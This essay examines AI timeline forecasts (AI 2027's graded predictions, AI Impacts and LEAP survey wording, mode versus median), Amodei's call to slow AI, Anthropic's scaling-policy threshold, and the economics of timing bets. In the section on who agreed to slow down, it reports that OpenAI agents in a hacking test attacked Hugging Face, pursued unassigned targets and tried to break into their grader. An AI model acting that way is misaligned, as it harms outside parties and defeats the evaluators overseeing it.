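AI 2027 describes month by month how automated AI research might lead to superintelligence during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had some standing as a forecaster because his 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had anticipated much of what followed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists exceptions, such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Kokotajlo also expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022.

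In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. The group gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier. For example, an event that the scenario places six months in but that takes a year gets a multiplier of 50%.

The results varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its $500 billion valuation came four months late. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace, or 0.66 times if compared with the graph published with AI 2027, which contained an error. The estimated speed-up of AI research also scored badly, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping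 when the scenario began, as a reply on Second Thoughts explains.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged within categories first and got 58% to 66%. Averaging all the predictions directly would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The group preferred the lower range because it considered compute growth the least informative about AI's abilities, which is a sound reason.

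By August, the estimate had risen to 70% to 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise may come from changes in scoring. They removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench Verified had been a clear miss, and began to grade public and internal research speed-ups separately. Revenue had also pulled further ahead of the scenario. The update lists public attention to AI as the largest numerical error. It calls the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss, because there was no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects as the scenario describes.

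The scenario's date was never a confident prediction. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved a year later. Reports that the group had abandoned 2027 often confused the most likely date with the median. The table, from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), gives Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, by which they mean a Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

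| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both dates moved later during 2025, mainly because the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model and concluded that the old one had overestimated how much partly automated research speeds up progress. This change moved its median forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, a bigger shift than any new evidence from that year caused.

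In 2026, the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder up from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. In November, as described earlier, all of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Forecasters who move their dates both earlier and later are probably responding to evidence. But Kokotajlo's date moved by about two years in eight months, so a two-year gap between two forecasters shouldn't be given much weight. Lifland's August forecast shows the uncertainty even more clearly, with a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

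### What the misses imply for dates of AGI

In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Their definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even if experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis, they may not be underestimating progress toward AGI.

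The AI Digest survey provides a small test of that reasoning. If accuracy about benchmarks were a good guide to AGI, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 should have forecast 2025 better than those who expected them later. Epoch AI found that the two groups did about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

One explanation is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly on how closely benchmark gains track progress toward AGI. An expert who chose 2050 because they expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did should now choose an earlier date. But the scores give less reason to change the date to someone who chose 2050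 because jobs involve much that tests leave out, and the small effect on employment so far gives that person no reason to move it earlier.

LEAP members' estimates of AI's impact by 2040 rose only slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Experts who answered both times raised theirs by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. But the superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which puts AI in the same class as electricity. These answers predate the autumn's mathematics results.

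The table's 13 rows also provide less evidence than their number suggests. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the mathematical proofs all improved as models became better at long chains of reasoning, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong about all of them. Todd counts only five formal forecasts of his own. The result fell within his stated range for three, and the other two were far too low. Todd and AI 2027 also graded their own forecasts and chose which ones to include, though both published enough detail for others to object.

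The evidence is good enough to justify correcting forecasts of test scores over the next year or two. Readers of a panel's median forecast should expect AI to reach the predicted score sooner, and should extend the recent trend instead of an average that includes the slower years before 2024. Todd's longer deadlines are a sensible starting point for adjusting company leaders' promises. Forecasts of AGI need a smaller correction and a wider range, because hardly any predictions about whole occupations have come due. A panel that forecast when AI would first run a company's accounts or manage a building site unaided would provide better evidence, though checking its forecasts could take years.

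## How wording and definitions change a forecast

The best evidence that wording changes a forecast comes from AI Impacts, the research project whose survey put a major mathematical result by AI around 2054. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking nearly the same questions each time. For some questions, it randomly assigns researchers to different versions, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come mostly from how the question was asked.

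### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey round, which 2,778 researchers answered. All had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. One group of 1,714 estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when the same would be true of every occupation, which the survey calls full automation of labour. Both groups were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption.

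The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while the second gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected people to have AI that does everything better than they do and leave it unused for generations. The groups were much closer about the earliest plausible dates, giving a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

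Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the occupation group considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, so they had difficult cases in mind. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs, where AI has since advanced fastest. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have overlooked the instruction about adoption.

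The last of these is an easy mistake to make, and even a careful report makes it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording rules out the deployment requirement. Language models drafted most of the report, but people reviewed it.

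The answers about single tasks are also inconsistent with the forecasts for HLMI. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in 27 years, three years after HLMI, when it could supposedly do everything. In the next round, the gap was 12 years. People probably answer the general question without checking it against particular cases, though one could argue that a problem no human has solved isn't a task that human workers do.

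AI Impacts collected answers for that next round, the newest, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in the one after it and 56 in this one. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey found its names.

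### A year or a probability

The survey also varied how people expressed their uncertainty. It gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability that the milestone would come within each. In 2023, the researchers who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040. Those who supplied probabilities gave it the same chance of arriving within 34 years, by 2057.

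The periods on the form may act as a hint. Someone who sees "50 years" might assume the event could reasonably take that long and reserve some probability for that, while someone who has to supply the years gets no such suggestion. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so their 2047 date gives equal weight to two groups whose forecasts differ by 17 years.

That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between 2022 and 2023. But the shift was real, because even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 answer for both versions combined, 37 years. The forecast for full automation of labour also moved 48 years earlier. A survey that keeps its wording the same can show which way opinion is moving, even if the date itself deserves little trust.

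Once the answers are in, the analysts fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose five people name 2030, 2035, 2045, 2080 and 2200, each with complete certainty. The average of their curves passes 50% in 2045, but the average of their dates is 2078.

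Adding a condition can change an answer as much as changing the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Estimates rose to 18% when the question assumed a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These must be the superforecasters' estimates, since the experts started higher, which means the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate without any new information about the world.

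Readers can also mistake a forecast of how a panel will vote for the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, seemed at first to give a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute corrected its report after critics pointed out that the question had asked something else. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to actual progress. If every expert were certain of that 23% share, they would give a zero chance that most of the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

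### Current forecasts side by side

The table shows when each group of forecasters thinks a milestone will more likely than not have been reached. The AI Impacts conditions come from the 2023 questionnaire.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | What it requires | Condition | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
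| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | The same for every occupation | None stated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | As above | As above | 2047 |
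| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | One system passes a fixed list of tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | One system passes a harder list, including a robotics test | None | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

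These seven forecasts are for very different milestones, so the middle one, 2042, doesn't summarize them well. Metaculus's easier list includes school mathematics and an old video game, while the harder one requires a robot to assemble a model car. A company could have a SAR that can do neither robotics nor courtroom work. People also use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Mowshowitz uses it for a system that can automate AI research, the AI Futures Project reserves it for a later stage, and Musk applied it to a mathematical proof.

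A forecast's date also depends on what the forecast assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. Multiplying these gives about a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, some years later. The SAR forecast doesn't account for a deliberate slowdown, so someone who expects companies or governments to slow AI down could agree with all of Lifland and colleagues' reasoning and still expect a SAR after 2027.

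The forecasts also date from different times. The institute's panel answered in April and May, before the summer when, according to Amodei, progress became drastically faster. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

If AGI is defined loosely, some researchers will say it already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% (23 people) said AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Only 19.4% (20 people) thought current methods were sufficient to reach AGI, fewer than said it already existed.

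Differences in wording explain only part of the gap between forecasts. HLMI includes physical work, which the institute's AGI mostly leaves out, so it should be the harder milestone, but the AI Impacts respondents put it eight years earlier. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would exist before 2028. That milestone is about as demanding as the institute's AGI, so most of the two-decade gap between their forecasts and those of the institute's experts must come from a real disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues also find that changing the framing within a single definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still often disagree.

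### The likeliest year and the median

Even a clearly defined forecast can mislead readers who mistake its mode, the most likely year, for its median, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. The median is usually later in AI forecasts, because the event can't happen before today but can be delayed for decades.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. If the forecaster later shifts every probability one year later, the mode becomes 2028 and the median 2030. A journalist who compares the old mode with the new median will report a delay of three years instead of one.

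*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a similar case. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 was their modal year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. A post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, had made the same point at the time and suggested reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures they considered possible.

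When AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, many reports compared the mode of its earlier forecast with the new model's median. The group listed the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror among them. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing the Guardian, repeated the error, telling Romanian readers that AI would probably learn to code autonomously in the early 2030s "and not in 2027". Kokotajlo's own median for an Automated Coder was then late 2029, although his date for AGI had also moved substantially later.

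In November 2026, Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all", as Mother Jones reports. Reading this as a return to the scenario's original date would understate his claim. In 2025, he thought 2027 was the most likely single year but still expected the event to come later, whereas he now thinks a SAR will probably arrive in 2027.

### Reading doublings on an ordinary chart

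Thinking in percentage points, a mistake Todd admits making, also distorts how people read past progress. Todd says a rise in a score from 2% to 4% should be compared to a rise from 10% to 20%, because the score doubles in both cases. People who think in percentage points see it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%.

This works only while scores are low, since a score of 60% can't double. Near the top, counting failures makes more sense, since they halve when a model goes from 96% to 98%. Progress may have been steady even if it looks negligible at both ends of an ordinary chart and rapid in the middle.

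The same problem affects time horizons. A chart with an ordinary scale might be 12 centimetres tall and run from zero to 12 hours, roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would be about half a millimetre above the bottom, and GPT-5's 214 minutes would be less than a third of the way up. Progress would look almost flat at first and then very steep. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the points lie much closer to a straight line.

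The logarithmic chart makes it easier to see whether the pace has changed, but it can make a forecast look safer than it is. Extending the line by a few centimetres may take it from hours to months, and the chart doesn't show whether the tasks still resemble real work. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal figures that they don't.

### Whether a metaphor moves estimates

Far more people hear that AI is in its first inning than read a survey's definition of HLMI. The AI Impacts survey varied its questions but not its metaphors, so its results can't show whether the first-inning metaphor changes people's expectations. A direct test would give three randomly assigned groups the same facts about AI, then tell one group that AI is in its first inning, tell another that it is at halftime, and give the third no metaphor. All three groups would then estimate the date of the same defined milestone.

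In the best-known related experiment, described in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report on crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same statistics. People who read about a beast were more likely to recommend policing and prison, by somewhat under 20 percentage points, while those who read about a virus more often wanted to look for causes and reform society. Few thought the metaphor had influenced them.

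Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, couldn't reproduce the effect in four experiments based on a follow-up version of the study. They added a report with no metaphor and found no reliable difference between the beast and virus versions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect reappeared. They argued that public opinion on crime had shifted and that the answer options had to reflect this. The effect may exist, but it seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

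Even if metaphors reliably changed people's views on crime policy, that wouldn't show that they can change a forecast date. The survey's fixed periods are a closer comparison because they may have suggested a timescale to respondents, as an inning can. Someone who thinks of the four years since ChatGPT as the first inning, and assumes that each of the other eight innings will last as long, would expect the game to end in 2058. People who have never thought about a date are probably easier to sway this way than forecasters who already have one. But until somebody tests this, there is no good reason to think the metaphor changes estimates by anything close to the 17-year gap between estimates from the two versions of the HLMI question.

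## How a judgement of AI's stage changes plans

When campaigners proposed pausing AI development in 2023, Dario Amodei thought the idea made little sense. In September 2026, he called on the industry to slow down. He had always judged a pause by what anyone would do with the extra time. He said the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

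This argument holds only if AI is advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet too powerful to control. Someone who thinks AI is much less advanced will see little benefit in slowing down, and someone who thinks it is nearly out of control may want to stop it altogether.

### Who agreed to slow down

Amodei based his call on the faster progress since the summer and on an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. The agents went after targets nobody had assigned them and tried to break into the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

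He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Anthropic committed only to letting in the outside evaluators.

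Sam Altman said OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the call, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect the public from misuse of a new model, but it wouldn't slow the feedback loop, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic depends on three unreleased models.

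Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei. The Indian Express lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump among those who disagreed. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China during any slowdown.

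Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. Anthropic's prospectus supports part of this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will do little beyond letting evaluators in unless the whole industry joins in, and that its business plan depends on AI that builds better AI. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without such AI.

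Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. In his November 30 essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

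The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic much less. Anthropic has lately finished a new internal model every month or two. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's improvements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. At Anthropic's recent pace, a model would often have a successor before its wait was over, and research would always run on AI that was a generation or two old. That would slow the loop noticeably but not stop it.

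### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Companies can also decide in advance what they will do when AI reaches a certain stage. Anthropic tries to do this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to have in place as its models become more capable. One threshold concerns automated research, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways of meeting it. A single model could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could observe, or expect, all of the following:

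- Its models make as much progress in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. Doubling the productivity of researchers isn't enough.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

METR's findings come close to meeting each of these conditions, which is why Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it hadn't by July 15.

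On November 10, Anthropic said in an amendment to its prospectus that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about where the research is heading and the other is about a single model. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and outsiders can't check the forecast because METR had to leave such forecasts out of its public report.

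Using a forecast is reasonable here because by the time a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic warned in one version of the prospectus that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and admitted in a later version that this had already happened.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans at that point include recording all critical AI development, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, doing ambitious security research, and systematically checking its models' alignment. The policy separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

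Many readers took earlier versions of the policy as firm promises. An Anthropic employee's personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise them, especially if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the current version a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so it depends on trust. The delay and the 14-day wait are what one would want from a company that had crossed its threshold. Amodei announced them 20 days after the filing, but outsiders can't tell whether the determination led to them or Anthropic would have done the same anyway.

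### Laws for a technology that keeps changing

Governments have more reason than companies to act early, because they are slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a law takes two years to pass and a turning point might come in one, a government that waits for certainty will be too late. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, also argues for acting before a turning point.

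Dean Ball warns of the opposite mistake, making rules too early, which can freeze a young technology. A writer at Lawfare similarly criticizes many state and federal bills for treating AI as static and uniform, and for defining it in ways that may not fit future models. For example, a law that applied only to models trained with a certain amount of compute might not cover a smaller model that gets its ability from reasoning longer before it answers. A company might also keep using an outdated safety test for years because the law required it, while a better one went unused.

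Amodei and Ball both expect AI to change quickly. Amodei concludes that legislators have to start now, while Ball argues that whatever they write now will soon be wrong. So they disagree more about whether a legislature can correct its mistakes than about AI's stage. A law that expires after three years, or that lets a regulator update the tests, answers much of Ball's objection. But companies can't plan around rules that keep changing, and they may lobby the regulator to weaken them.

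*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that legislation require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety conditions that companies must meet before advancing further. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and let states go beyond it. This approach makes it easier to add missing rules but harder to remove bad ones, so it suits someone who worries more about acting too late than about passing bad rules.

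Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about the states but doubts that the rules would have much force. A company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and revealed little, and companies aren't giving evaluators all the access employees have because they have trade secrets to protect. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build such AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely.

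Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that expectations about speed explain many of these differences. A legislator who expects AI to improve gradually for 20 years can let courts and regulators learn from small accidents, while one who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 has time to pass perhaps one law.

So far, the Trump administration has refused a slowdown and encouraged companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. But it has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its accord with AI companies calls for steps similar to Amodei's evaluators. A hotline costs little and would be useful at almost any stage, so even a president who sees no turning point ahead can agree to set one up.

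The *International AI Safety Report 2026* advises governments to prepare for AI progress to slow, continue or accelerate sharply. It says they face an "evidence dilemma" because acting before the evidence is clear may lead to measures that don't work, while waiting for it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Data centres as a bet on timing

The belief that AI is early supports very large investments, because if most demand is still to come, a company that builds data centres now will have capacity when customers arrive. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the about $68 billion Anthropic would take in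 over a year at its third-quarter rate.

Much of the rest extends through 2045. Spread evenly over those 18 years, it would be about $46 billion a year, well below Anthropic's current rate of revenue. Meeting the commitments therefore depends on Anthropic keeping its customers, not on AI transforming the economy. But the payments may be concentrated in the early years. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under contracts without fixed amounts.

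Anthropic can't back out of most of its computing contracts as easily as investors can sell a share. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion in computing agreements over the next decade, most of them impossible to cancel. Anthropic held $131 billion in reserve, by Mowshowitz's account, and expected to raise about $85 billion more from its share sale and a private placement. Together, these would cover about three years of payments at next year's level, though Anthropic has other costs too. It could probably survive demand that came a year late, but it might not survive a five-year delay.

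The chips in a data centre lose value much faster than the building. Suppose an investor spends $100 million on chips that earn $30 million in their first year, then $26 million, $22 million, $18 million and $14 million as newer chips take over the best-paid work. Over five years they bring in $110 million, a small profit before power and interest. If customers arrive two years late and the chips sit idle until then, they bring in only $54 million. Suppose the investor instead puts the $100 million into a building that earns $6 million a year for 25 years. A two-year delay cuts its income from $150 million to $138 million, which is still a profit.

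The belief that AI is at an early stage is a risky reason to buy chips. If demand is still to come, chips bought today might be outdated before anyone needs them. To justify the purchase, an investor needs to know when that demand will arrive, and the "first inning" claim doesn't include a date. Land, buildings and power connections are easier to justify if AI is early, because they will still be useful if demand takes ten years to arrive.

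Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its decision to slow down with a six-week waiting period, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious threat to the company.

The risk extends beyond people who choose to invest in AI. The New Republic reports that AI stocks accounted for nearly three-quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. People whose pensions are in ordinary index funds therefore have a stake in AI's timing, even if they have no opinion about it.

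### Careers and company software

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, two months before they began trading. Such an expensive decision is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he is right.

Most people face a smaller version of the chip buyer's problem, because training also takes time to pay for itself. Suppose a degree would cost a woman $60,000, including lost pay, and raise her income by $10,000 a year. If the raise lasts ten years, she gains $40,000. If AI ends it after three, she loses $30,000. A short course would cost $10,000 and add $3,000 a year, so she would gain $20,000 over ten years or lose $1,000 over three. The degree has the higher expected gain unless she thinks the chance of the three-year outcome is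 more than about 41%.

That chance differs from the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then. Employers, regulators and customers may keep people in a job long after AI could do it, especially where the law requires a licence. But employers might also stop hiring beginners well before AI can replace an experienced worker, as may already be happening in the most exposed jobs. A student should therefore look at hiring in a particular occupation as well as AGI forecasts. People can also overreact to short timelines. Someone who abandons a degree or spends their savings because they expect everything to change in 2027 will be in serious trouble if it doesn't.

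Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, told Marketplace that now is the time to prepare. For a company, that could mean signing one-year contracts for AI tools instead of five-year ones, keeping staff who can check AI's work, and testing each major new model on a sample of the company's own tasks. How much to spend now on adoption depends on what limits the gains. If gains build up with practice, as He and colleagues found at one software company, a company that starts late falls behind. If they come mainly from better models, as Demirer and colleagues' results suggest, a company that waits can catch up quickly by buying the latest model.

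### One decision worked through

All the planners above have to decide whether to spend money or time now on protection against something that may not happen. Suppose preparing for a turning point means losing 1 unit, such as a million dollars or a month, and being unprepared when one arrives means losing 20. If *p* is the chance of a turning point in the period that matters, the average loss without preparation is 20*p* units. Preparing is the smaller loss when *p* exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

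This assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction *e*, it is worthwhile when

p > 1 / (20e)

If preparing is 50% effective, it is worth the cost only when *p* exceeds 10%. If it is 5% effective or less, it is never worth the cost, even if the turning point is certain. Someone who wants to spend money on AI safety therefore needs evidence both that a measure works and that the danger is near.

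The threshold also depends on how easily a decision can be reversed if no turning point arrives. A company that hires extra security staff for a year can then let them go and avoid most of the later cost, but a country that passes a bad law may be unable to repeal it.

| Situation | Preparing pays once the chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| Preparation prevents the whole loss | 5% |
| It prevents half the loss | 10% |
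| It prevents a tenth of the loss | 50% |
| It prevents the whole loss, and the planner recovers 0.8 of the cost if no turning point comes | 1% |
| It prevents the whole loss, but does 5 units of further harm if no turning point comes | 24% |
| It prevents the whole loss, but the planner would have borne only a tenth of it | 50% |

The row with 5 units of further harm illustrates Ball's argument with numbers. A person who gives a turning point a 15% chance should support a measure that is easy to undo and oppose one that does lasting damage. The last row shows why Amodei wants legislation. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company that made it, so a company that considers only its own losses would prepare much too late.

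Waiting can be better than preparing now even when the chance of a turning point is above the threshold. Suppose the total chance is 10%, twice the 5% threshold, with 2 of those 10 points in the coming year. Suppose also that clear warning signs will appear by the end of that year if a turning point is on its way. A planner who waits has an expected loss of 0.4 during the year (2% of 20) and then pays to prepare only if the signs appear, which adds 0.08 (8% of 1). The total is 0.48, less than half the cost of preparing now.

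That result depends on good warnings. If the signs appear only half the time, waiting costs 1.24 and the planner should prepare at once. Preparing at once is also better if the signs are perfect but 6 of the 10 points fall in the coming year. Waiting also fails if preparation takes longer than the warning allows.

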